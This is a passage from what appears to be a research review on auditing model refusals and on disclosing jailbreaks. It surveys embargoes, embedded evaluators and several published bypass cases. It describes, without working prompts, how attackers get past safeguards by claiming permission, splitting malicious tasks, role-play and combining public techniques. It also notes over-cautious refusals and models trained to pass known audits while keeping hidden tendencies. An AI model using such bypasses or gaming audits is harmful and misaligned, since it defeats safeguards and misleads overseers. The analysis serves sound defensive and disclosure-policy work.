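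Liu and colleagues then copied activations between runs in which the model answered and matching runs in which it refused. Copying from an answering run into a refusing run at one position in the text made the model answer every time. Copying in the opposite direction never restored an explicit refusal when done at one position, but did so in 84% of cases when done at three.

An audit based only on a probe can therefore overstate how much an auditor knows about a model's behaviour. The probe shows that the model contains the information, but not how easily a user could extract it. The result also qualifies Arditi and colleagues' finding that adding one direction makes a model refuse. In two larger Qwen models, Liu and colleagues found a clear average difference between answering and refusing, but adding or removing it had little effect. A developer who finds such a direction still has to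 test whether strengthening it reliably makes the model refuse.

Liu and colleagues had the model withhold answers on instruction, a more controlled task than refusing after safety training, so that they could get matching runs. They found a similar imbalance in a rougher test with harmful prompts, but those examples varied more and the evidence was weaker.

Refusals can also be misleading. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) tested small models on 75 biology prompts over a hackathon weekend. One version of Google's Gemma 4 refused 65 of them in the standard set-up and none after a modest change. Since 23 of the prompts were harmless, at least 13 of the 65 refusals were unnecessary. An auditor who tried only the standard set-up might have called this model cautious, when it was over-cautious and its refusals were easy to remove. DeLeeuw also proposed a measure of whether a model's internal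 activity matches its refusal. But after the measure was recalibrated on differently worded prompts, it ranked harmless and hazardous prompts in the wrong order for another Gemma model.

### Publishing an audit method

Other researchers need the details of an audit to check it, especially when it uses a jailbreak, because the jailbreak itself can suggest the model's answers. Casademunt and colleagues released all their prompts, code and transcripts, so anyone can download the same models and repeat the work.

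Attackers can use the same material. In this case the added risk seems small, because most of the techniques were already known and facts about Tiananmen are not dangerous. The risk would be larger for a new technique that also extracted weapons knowledge from a hosted model, and the general dispute over publishing bypasses is largely about such cases.

Training a model to resist a published jailbreak usually makes users safer, but if auditors use the same jailbreak, the training can make their audits stop working. The next auditor will recover fewer hidden answers and may conclude that the developer has removed the censorship, when the model has only learned to resist the test. This can happen without the developer intending it. Anthropic apparently trained Claude v1.3 against role-play attacks for good safety reasons, and that training would also have hindered an auditor who relied on role-play.

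It is unclear how often this happens. Perplexity's clean test result shows that a model can pass a known test and still refuse on other questions, but it doesn't show that anyone trained the model to pass. The danger is also smaller for open-weight models, because an auditor can keep the old weights and rerun the original test on them.

Researchers can publish part of an audit. DeLeeuw published the method but restricted access to the most hazardous prompts. Keeping some questions private also makes it harder to train a model on the test, although outsiders then can't check as much of the result themselves. Rager and colleagues' program generates its own subjects, so a developer can't simply train on a fixed list. But training a model against the jailbreak that the program relies on could still disable the program.

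### Privileged access instead of a bypass

Auditors can ask about dangerous subjects without a jailbreak if the developer gives them a version of the model without refusal training, like the one Anthropic used to generate examples for its classifiers. They then have no new bypass to publish. This version shows what dangerous information the model contains but not how the released model behaves, so a good audit needs to test both versions. Access to the training data also reduces the testing needed. Anyone can read which subjects Tulu-3's developer trained it to refuse, so auditors need to test only for refusals it learned by generalising.

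All of this depends on the developer's cooperation. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by the evaluation nonprofit METR, lists METR's assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships but marks those of DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement". Outside methods may be the only ones available for the models in the censorship studies.

In autumn 2026, two developers began placing outside evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in October. Anthropic says it can't publish all its safety evidence because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished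 model come too late to catch problems that arise during development.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot with access to a handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and to some internal tests. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, and it must approve the staff Transluce sends.

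The right to publish matters as much as access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the terms of METR's arrangement with Anthropic, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms.

| Evaluator and company | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can say about the gaps |
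|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture; no veto over publication | Whether it considers a redaction justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable; also anything learned from staff that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |
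| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce's restriction on internal-only models is the most serious of these, because an audit might find its worst problem in a model the public has never heard of. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public, will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce does not consider its access comparable to an employee's.

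OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to staff and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and it expects to deepen the arrangements. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

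Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic socially and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR discloses its social ties to AI companies and takes no payment for its assessments. This partly answers the objection, but METR still has a reason to be tactful because it could lose its access.

Readers also have to trust the evaluator about what a report leaves out. METR had access to four developers' internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Readers can't check this. In November 2026, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in a METR report on AI research at Anthropic. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the unredacted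 version and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

Embedding evaluators with the developer keeps an audit method away from attackers, but it doesn't hide the method from the developer, especially if the evaluators run their tests on the developer's systems. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix findings before assessors publish them. That delay is reasonable for a dangerous flaw. For a hidden tendency, though, the quickest fix may be to train away the behaviour that the test detected and leave the tendency in place. Evaluators who can inspect the training data and earlier versions of the model are more likely than outsiders to notice this, if they keep their access until after the fix.

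## Should methods that bypass safety be published?

Anyone who finds a new jailbreak has to decide who should learn about it. Publishing the method helps developers defend against it, but it also helps attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed a framework for comparing these two effects. The framework predates research on language model jailbreaks, but most of the arguments about publishing jailbreaks fit into it.

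### Who gains from a publication

A paper doesn't help attackers who would have found the method themselves or got it from each other, or who don't read research or can't apply it. Some papers contain everything an attack requires, while others are useful only to people with money and further expertise.

People gain most from a published method if they are capable enough to use it but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls in it depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight mainly helps experts who had almost reached it on their own, while working code mainly helps beginners, because an expert could write the code after reading the paper.

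Publishing an attack also helps defenders only if they didn't already know about the weakness and the paper leads to a fix. Whether it does depends on how many people start looking for a fix, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to deliver to everyone at risk. A website's owner can fix a flaw once for all its visitors. But in 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to stop using master keys. That would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world.

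The framework covers only security, so a paper might still be worth publishing for its scientific value even if it helps attackers slightly more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common justification that another team will soon publish the same thing or that similar work already exists. Every researcher in a field can say this, so Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule makes sense for new methods but seems too strict for old ones, since nobody can withdraw an attack that has been online for years.

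### From GPT-2 to jailbreaks

The dispute over publishing began in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the weights of its larger GPT-2 language models. The company feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. It called its gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from software security, where researchers usually tell a program's maker about a flaw before they tell the public.

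OpenAI's critics also drew on ideas from software security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model to write fake news, and published the code. They argued that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that it carried dangers and gave them as a reason for openness. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

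Shevlane and Dafoe thought software security was a poor guide to publishing AI research. A software company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates install it. Software flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers would probably find many of them without publication. Fake text exploits people's trust in what they read, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe also describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People would lose something useful if they stopped trusting voices they recognise, and software to detect fakes might have to monitor everyone's calls. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than it does in software.

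That conclusion applies only partly to jailbreaks. A jailbreak of a hosted model is more like a software flaw than fake news, because one company controls the model and can change its safeguards for everyone at once. But the change may block only the known attack and close variants, whereas a good software patch removes the flaw. Open-weight models are more like the master-key locks, since nobody can repair downloaded copies.

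### Do attackers already know?

Researchers often justify publishing a jailbreak by saying that attackers have plenty of other methods. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) argue that their attacks are no more powerful than existing jailbreaks and that uncensored models are already available. They add that researchers should solve these problems now, before language models can carry out harmful instructions in extremely harmful ways on their own. That argument gets weaker as models improve. By June 2026, the US government considered one reported jailbreak serious enough to restrict access to two models.

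Reports on real attackers give some support to the claim that attackers already have what they need. Google's report *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) described attempts to jailbreak its Gemini models as basic and based on public prompts. Bitdefender quotes its finding that attackers copied these prompts and made small changes to the final instruction, for example to request ransomware. Gemini's safeguards held, and TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* adds that the attackers failed to find new techniques. So attackers use published jailbreaks, but Google could read the same prompts and prepare for them. Google was also reporting on its own product and could count only the attempts it noticed.

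More than a year later, attackers linked to China and North Korea were still using simple false stories, such as claiming to be a security expert, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Attackers worked hard to get anonymous access to the best models, using automated sign-ups and repeated free trials. Some also tried to make a model better at finding new software flaws by using an archive of more than 85,000 flaws that a Chinese website had collected between 2010 and 2016. The archive didn't contain jailbreaks, but its reuse shows that attackers can find a new use for published material a decade later.

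Cisco's security group Talos collected logs that AI coding tools had left on attackers' computers. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that the logs contained no sophisticated bypass techniques. Most of the time, the attackers simply said they had permission and the model complied. One switched to an uncensored model after being refused. Others split a malicious project into separate tasks, as Mascellino (2026) describes in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*.

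A new jailbreak paper would have given the attackers in the Talos logs little that they needed. But the logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, and most of the work involved computer code, where malicious requests often look like ordinary ones. Someone who wants help with a nerve agent may face much stricter filters, so a published universal jailbreak would help that person more than it would help these hackers.

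Some criminals depend on jailbreaks. A Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models, according to Mascellino's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (2026). *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) describes Kriminal.ai, a subscription service that resells jailbroken access to Grok and advertises its prices on the open web. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks. None of these accounts shows whether the jailbreaks came from published research.

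Resale also lets more people benefit from a paper, because one person who can apply the method can sell the result to people who can't. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Skill*, showed that software can now turn published attack papers into reusable tools, which weakens the claim that such papers help only experts.

Attack tools can spread quickly once anyone can download them. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had automated its hacking with AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, every kind of attacker the company investigated was working this way, and public software reproduced much of the set-up. This software automates hacking and doesn't itself bypass refusals, but the case shows that a technique can spread from a suspected state-sponsored group to lone individuals in less than a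 year.

The same report found no malicious hacking with Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, only with its less capable ones. Stronger safeguards may be the reason, though Fable was also available for only the last few months of the period the report covered.

The claim that attackers already know a method is convincing when the method is a small variation on a familiar trick, especially in hacking. It is much less convincing for a new method that defeats the filters on weapons questions, because there is little sign that ordinary criminals can find such methods themselves.

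### How much do defenders need to know?

People who publish attacks also argue that defenders need examples of them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer can defend a model with only a few. They ran six known types of attack on three models, each guarded by an input filter, and gave the defence a few successful attempts. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each type, aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using these imitations, and the best was to retrain the filter on them together with ordinary conversations.

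With one real example of each type of attack, retraining the filter reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same type by 99.6%, and of altered versions it had not seen by 93.6%. An attack that had worked half the time would then work 0.2% of the time, or 3.2% in an altered version. A filter based on text patterns also did well against attacks of the same type but was much weaker against altered ones. Using more imitations of the attacks helped a great deal, while using a better model to write them helped only a little.

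The retrained filter blocked few additional harmless requests, perhaps partly because the training conversations came from the same public collection as the test. Peng and colleagues also prepared the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep changing an attack until it got past the new filter. A developer can respond only after noticing a jailbreak, and the experiment assumed that the developer could detect harmful answers after sending them to users.

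These results give good reason to report a jailbreak to the model's developer but little reason to publish it. If one example is enough to train the model against a jailbreak, a private report can provide it, and the developer can start retraining before most attackers have heard of the method.

Reporting a jailbreak privately to only one company can leave others exposed. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* reports that researchers have found jailbreaks on small open-weight models that transferred directly to leading systems. Transfer makes publication more dangerous, because one paper can give attackers a way to jailbreak several companies' models, and those companies may fix the problem at different speeds. But it also means more defenders need the information.

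Developers can share attacks among themselves without publishing them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with an agreement for this purpose. A small company that builds its own filter may not have access to the attacks they share. Publication would reach that company, but so would a wider list of trusted recipients.

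Information meant for defenders can also help attackers. Grover's developers built a detector for fake articles and found that articles that got past it were harder to detect, unless the developers retrained the detector on those articles. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. A public jailbreak filter has the same problem, since an attacker can test attacks against it in private.

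In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) gives a stronger reason to publish at least the general idea of an attack. Carlini has spent a career breaking computer systems, including many proposed defences for machine learning. Early on, Carlini and a colleague found that more than half of the Chrome browser extensions they studied were vulnerable. They reported the flaws to the developers, who fixed them. They then published the paper because the same kinds of mistake would recur in other extensions. Developers of new extensions need to understand the mistake, but they don't need a working attack on someone else's extension.

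### Does publicity get flaws fixed?

People also often argue that secrecy protects weak systems. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Swire, who compared open-source software with military defences. Flaws in public code are hard to keep secret, and publicity encourages programmers to fix them. But an army gains little by publishing the location of its landmines, because outsiders have little to teach it. A hosted model is more like open-source software, because anyone with an account can look for jailbreaks and the developer can learn from what outsiders find.

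Carlini's experience supports the view that others will find a flaw sooner or later. He and his colleagues discovered how to extract part of a hosted language model, and OpenAI deployed a fix before they published the attack. Another team independently published the same attack a week later, so it would soon have become public anyway. OpenAI also had 90 days to address a different attack, which recovered training data from ChatGPT. Neither attack was a jailbreak, but both show that a private report can work when the developer is willing to act.

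xAI, the company behind Grok, has been less responsive. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent it evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A researcher told the company in June 2026 about a flaw that let attackers steal Grok users' data, and it was still leaking data when the press covered it in August, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026). These cases show that researchers can't count on a fix after reporting a flaw privately, though two cases from one company don't show how often private reports fail across the industry.

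Publicity would not necessarily have produced one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple techniques that were already public. Years of publication had not closed these gaps, perhaps because the developers had blocked each technique separately and overlooked the combinations.

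Developers also disagree with researchers about how hard the repairs are. Google has said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as Peng and colleagues did. A company can usually act quickly against a known family of attacks, and it should, even though the general weakness of refusal remains.

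Pressure affects developers' priorities. After the US government intervened over Fable 5, Anthropic opened a channel for anyone to report hacking-related jailbreaks of the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this pressure explains why the company is more open about hacking than about weapons of mass destruction. But the government applied the pressure after learning of a jailbreak, and that didn't require anyone to release a working attack to the public.

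Governments and the public have a good claim to some evidence. Companies advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to play down a successful attack. Voters and officials need to know that a safeguard failed, how dangerous the model's answers were and how long the repair took. A report can include all of this without the prompt. Readers then have to trust whoever tested the jailbreak, which is a drawback, but a second tester with access to the prompt can reduce it.

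### When nobody can fix the flaw

Carlini's advice on flaws that nobody can fix seems to contradict Shevlane and Dafoe's framework. He recommends giving developers time to repair a flaw if they can, and publishing at once if they can't. Shevlane and Dafoe treat the lack of a fix as a reason for caution, because defenders gain so little from publication. They compare such knowledge to the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, which helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help it build better bunkers.

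Carlini's main example is Glaze, a program that adds noise to artists' pictures so that AI models can't learn from them properly. Anyone can save a posted picture and wait for a way to remove the noise, and a later version of Glaze can't protect the saved copy. Delay would have led more artists to post pictures with protection that didn't work, so Carlini and his colleagues published their attack without waiting for a patch.

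But Carlini did the opposite with a flaw in the enrolment system at Berkeley, where he was a student. An attacker could have used it to make other students withdraw from the university. The people who built the ageing system had left, and students couldn't stop using it. He kept the flaw secret for four years, because publication would not have reduced the harm.

The two cases suggest that the usual argument for immediate publication depends on whether the people at risk can protect themselves once they know about the flaw. Artists could stop relying on Glaze, but students had to enrol. People whom a criminal might harm with an open-weight model are like the students, because they didn't choose the model and can't stop the criminal from using it. The argument is therefore weak here, even though the flaw is as permanent as the one in Glaze.

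A developer about to release open weights should know if the planned defence fails, because it can still cancel the release or remove dangerous material from the training data first. Hossain and colleagues' tests of tamper resistance are useful for this reason. The developer needs the result and enough detail to check it, but not a polished program that removes the defence in one step.

The danger also depends on what attackers already have. Versions of popular open models with refusal removed circulate widely enough that another way of removing it changes little. A method that restores dangerous knowledge to a model trained without it could give attackers something new.

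### Is one more attack worth a paper?

Rando (2025) objects on scientific grounds in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, arguing that most new attacks teach researchers very little. Rando compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition test on which teams competed for slightly better scores. A typical jailbreak paper takes a known weakness, varies the attack and reports a 5% higher success rate. Researchers who evaluate defences still use an early automated attack instead of its slightly improved successors.

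Rando says software security developed differently. After the classic paper on buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, the important papers introduced new ways to exploit the flaw or defences against it, and researchers didn't produce hundreds of variations. Rando would like jailbreak research to concentrate on breaking systems whose developers call them robust and on new kinds of system, such as models that act as agents. He thinks researchers should not work on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason.

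Some colleagues replied that researchers are bad judges of their own work and tend to think theirs is the paper worth writing. Rando agrees and suggests asking outsiders early. Others said that even small contributions bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this, but would point newcomers towards more promising problems.

A third reply was that systems are getting harder to break. Rando attributes most of this progress to closed products with many components, which protect users but make it harder for outsiders to understand what works. The layered filters around hosted models fit this description, and they may stop most attackers even if researchers have made little progress on refusal itself.

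Research on defences has had similar problems. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that a decade of work on adversarial robustness, models' ability to withstand deliberately misleading inputs, brought little measurable progress. Most of the defences that seemed effective were later tested and found to be flawed. This supports Rando's complaint about chasing scores. It also shows why some attack papers are necessary, because without those later tests developers might still rely on the defences.

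Small improvements in an attack's success rate are hard to interpret because papers use different harmful requests, allow different numbers of attempts and judge the answers differently. A method that tries each request 50 times can look stronger than one that tries it once, even if each attempt is less likely to succeed.

Rando's test sorts papers by what scientists can learn from them, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Scientists learn little from another variation on an old role-play trick, and it is mostly harmless. A paper that shows how to break a widely trusted filter is the kind Rando wants, but it may also be the most useful to an attacker. Its authors still have to decide how much of the method to publish and when.

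### How much does a delay help?

An embargo is an agreed period during which nobody publishes a reported flaw. Suppose 10 criminal groups already know a jailbreak, and 40 more would start using it on the day of publication. A researcher reports it to the developer on day 0. For a hosted model, the embargo lasts until the developer has fixed the flaw. For an open-weight model, nobody can fix it, so the researcher waits 14 days before publishing.

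The table gives two measures for this illustrative case. Public exposure is the number of days on which anyone can read about the method and use it. One group-day means that one criminal group can use the method for one day. The open-weight figures cover the first year.

| Illustrative case | Public exposure with embargo | Public exposure without embargo | Group-days with embargo | Group-days without embargo |
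|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, fixed in 14 days either way | 0 days | 14 days | 140 | 700 |
| Hosted model, fixed in 90 days after a private report but 14 days after publication | 0 days | 14 days | 900 | 700 |
| Open-weight model, never fixed | 351 days | 365 days | 17,690 | 18,250 |

If the developer takes 14 days to release a fix with or without an embargo, the embargo prevents 560 group-days of misuse, or 80% of the total. The rest is misuse by the 10 groups that already knew the method. Counting only public exposure would miss it, because public exposure is zero under any embargo that ends with a fix.

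Secrecy does more harm than publication if the developer works much more slowly without publicity. The break-even point is 70 days, because 10 groups with 70 days each have the same total time to use the jailbreak as 50 groups with 14 days each. If the fix takes 90 days without publicity, secrecy is worse. The case for an embargo therefore depends on the developer acting on a private report, and it is much weaker if the company sends only automated replies.

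The break-even point also depends on how many attackers already know the jailbreak. If only one group knew it and 49 would learn it from the paper, the developer could take up to 700 days to fix it before secrecy became worse than publication. That figure is too high, since more groups would probably discover the method in the meantime. The calculation also treats all groups alike, although one group that wants a biological weapon could matter more than 40 that want to write scam emails.

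For the open-weight model, the embargo reduces misuse in the first year by only 3%, so whether the researcher publishes the method at all matters more than when. If the method stayed secret and nobody else discovered it, there would be 3,650 group-days of misuse, a fifth as many as with immediate publication.

That conclusion reverses if most attackers can already do the same thing another way. Suppose 49 of the 50 groups can already remove the model's refusal. Publishing a new method then adds one group and 365 group-days to the existing 17,885, an increase of about 2%. This roughly describes ordinary refusal in popular open models. For a defence that attackers haven't yet beaten, such as a well-filtered training set, the original assumption of 10 and 40 may be too optimistic, because possibly none of the groups know how to beat it.

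## How do researchers disclose a bypass, and what do they hold back?

Researchers who decide against immediate publication usually follow coordinated disclosure, a procedure from software security. They tell the affected developer first and publish after a fix or an agreed delay. This works well when the developer can fix the flaw completely. Developers can rarely do that with jailbreaks, so researchers who publish one often keep part of it secret permanently.

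### How software security handles a flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program sends its maker a private report with enough detail to reproduce the problem. They agree on an embargo, during which the maker confirms the flaw and writes a patch. Once users can install the patch, the maker or the researcher publishes an advisory that describes the flaw and the fix. If the maker ignores the report, the researcher can still publish when the embargo ends, which gives the maker a reason to act.

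Researchers and companies reached this compromise only after a long struggle, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has acted as a go-between. It accepts reports, arranges fixes with all the affected companies and helps publish advisories once the fixes are out, so no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. US civilian agencies and federal IT contractors must now have a disclosure policy, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems.

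Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe an embargo of a few months as the traditional norm, but some open-source mailing lists allow at most 14 days, as Dahlman (2026) notes in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Dahlman also points out that training a large model takes much longer than 14 days, so a flaw described to an AI assistant is unlikely to leak through the assistant's later training before such an embargo ends.

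Language models can also make embargoes less useful. If a researcher found a flaw with the help of a widely available model, attackers with the same model may find it within days, and the embargo would then mostly keep the information from defenders.

### Why the procedure fits model safeguards badly

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute see a role for this approach in protecting AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But the procedure depends on a private report leading to a fix. In *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) warned that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a vulnerability only partly and at considerable expense.

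In one of their examples, subtle noise in a picture can fool image classifiers. The winning entry in a competition to fix this weakness lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79% to 62% and required extra training on more than a billion images. The noise still fooled it more than half the time. OpenAI left a bug in GPT-3 unfixed because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

Hosted chatbots have been easier to repair than these examples suggest, because a developer can retrain a separate filter without changing the model. But some altered attacks still got past the filters that Peng and colleagues retrained. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues explain in *Position: Mind the Gap* that attackers often have dozens or even hundreds of ways to compute a harmful change to an input. They conclude that developers may be unable to fix some reported weaknesses.

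It is also hard to tell when a developer has fixed a jailbreak, because the same prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a jailbreak worked on 20% of attempts before a repair and works on 2% afterwards. If the attempts are independent, a developer who tries it 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing it fail every time and may declare it fixed. An attacker who tries it 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer would need 299 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. An embargo that lasts "until the fix" therefore has no clear end unless the researcher and developer agree on a success rate and a number of trials.

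A jailbreak can also affect several companies at once. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would send each report to every organisation that subscribes to the relevant model or type of harm. This would reach more defenders, but any of them could leak the report. If each had an independent 3% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak among ten recipients would be 26%. The companies will also finish their repairs at different times, so the researcher must either wait for the slowest or publish while some models are still vulnerable. *FLARE-AI* describes Vultron, a formal model from software security of how a disclosure with many parties moves from one stage to the next, but there are few precedents for applying such procedures to machine learning.

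Nobody can deliver a fix to model weights that have already been downloaded. Lohn and Hoffman compare systems without patches to old Windows XP computers, which left Britain's National Health Service particularly exposed to the WannaCry attack in 2017. They recommend warning users as well as makers, so that users can protect themselves. A warning helps someone whose phone has an unreliable face lock, because they can turn it off, but it helps much less with a jailbroken open-weight model, because the user may want the safeguard to fail. Businesses that offer an open model to their customers are an exception, since they can add a filter.

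Lohn and Hoffman also wanted disclosures to include working attacks, so that security teams could test their own systems. They considered this fairly safe because attacks on machine learning were brittle and often failed outside the laboratory. That part of their advice is out of date for language models, because some jailbreaks work on many requests and can be reused without technical skill.

Bieringer and colleagues suggest replacing individual disclosures with "disclosure datasets". Organisations would collect harmful prompts and share them in batches, which would spread the work of preparing the data and let developers strengthen their systems against many attacks at once. But someone who found a jailbreak just after one batch would have to wait for the next to disclose it. A public batch would also give attackers a ready-made set of harmful prompts, so the idea suits private sharing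 among developers better than publication.

### Five decisions compared

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack that got past safety classifiers at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers told both companies at least six weeks before publication, and both replicated the attack in partnership with the institute. The paper leaves out the attack strings, the code and significant parts of the algorithm. To check that they had left out enough, the researchers watched experienced research engineers try to rebuild the attack from the public version, and concluded that this would take substantial further research and development.

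Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026), who work for the security company Adversa AI, found a new type of jailbreak that worked on some OpenAI models. They gave OpenAI the full details before publishing *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, which shows the structure of their prompts with the harmful examples removed.

Other researchers have made different choices about disclosure. A team that studied attacks on AI agents, which are models that can use tools, released full transcripts only for open-weight models. A researcher who tested known types of jailbreak on three commercial models told none of the developers. Another researcher accidentally discovered a universal jailbreak while building a system to monitor AI agents, and described it publicly without releasing the prompt.

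| Case | Who heard first | Notice before publication | What the researchers withheld | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues | Anthropic and OpenAI | At least six weeks | Attack strings, code and parts of the algorithm | Defenders need to know about this type of attack, but a working version would help attackers |
| Polyakov and Kuznetsov | OpenAI | Some, of unspecified length | Harmful examples and most of the models' harmful answers; full answers on request | Anyone can use the method, so secrecy would protect little |
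| Study of attacks on agents | Nobody yet; the team planned to contact developers | None specified | Successful attack strings for commercial models | To prevent immediate use against live products |
| Test of three commercial models | Nobody | None | Exact prompts and two of the five test tasks; available to researchers on request | The types of jailbreak were already public, but the exact wording might help attackers |
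| Accidental universal jailbreak | Developers with a reporting route | Reporting began in September 2025, months before publication | The prompt and how its parts fit together; a private report on request | Every technique was already public, but the combination still worked |

When Davies and colleagues published, both companies were still working on defences. Users therefore relied partly on the withheld details for protection, whereas in ordinary software disclosure they would have had a patch. Publishing at that point seems justified, because no patch could remove the underlying weakness. The paper's main lesson, that developers should monitor patterns across many requests, was also useful to companies the institute hadn't tested.

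The test with engineers is a good idea because it gives the researchers some evidence of what others could do, instead of a guess. In their statement on the paper's impact, Davies and colleagues don't report how many engineers took part or how long they tried. Wu and colleagues showed that software can now turn attack papers into tools too, so a similar test should include AI agents. It should also allow for those agents improving, because the researchers can't withdraw the paper when better ones appear.

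Polyakov and Kuznetsov's case for openness is weaker. They argue that concealing their attack has limited security benefit because anyone with ordinary access to a model can carry it out. But an attack can be easy to use and still hard to discover, and according to Shevlane and Dafoe, that is when publication helps attackers most. Polyakov and Kuznetsov would need evidence that attackers already knew the method or would soon have found it.

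The team that studied AI agents protected the models that developers can repair but released transcripts for models that nobody can repair. This looks backwards, although the transcripts probably give attackers of open models little that they don't already have. The bigger problem is that attacks the team developed on an open model also worked on some commercial ones, so the public transcripts and the code it planned to release may help people attack the products it wanted to protect.

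The researcher who told no developer had a reasonable argument, because coordinated disclosure is meant for flaws the developer doesn't know about. But the researcher also withheld the prompts because their exact wording might help attackers. Wording that could help attackers would probably have helped the developers too, and a private report would have taken very little effort.

The accidental discovery shows how much a researcher can publish without revealing the attack. The researcher tested 23 models and removed parts of the prompt one at a time to find out which mattered, but identified those parts only by number. Developers can learn from this to test combinations of old techniques. The researcher was still unsure whether publishing was wise, because attackers can also use a list of the most vulnerable models to choose targets.

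### Graded release

Benchmarks make the problem harder, because a public test has to stay useful after its results come out. JailbreakBench, for example, requires people who submit attacks to make them public. Anyone can then repeat the tests, but developers can train their models to pass them.

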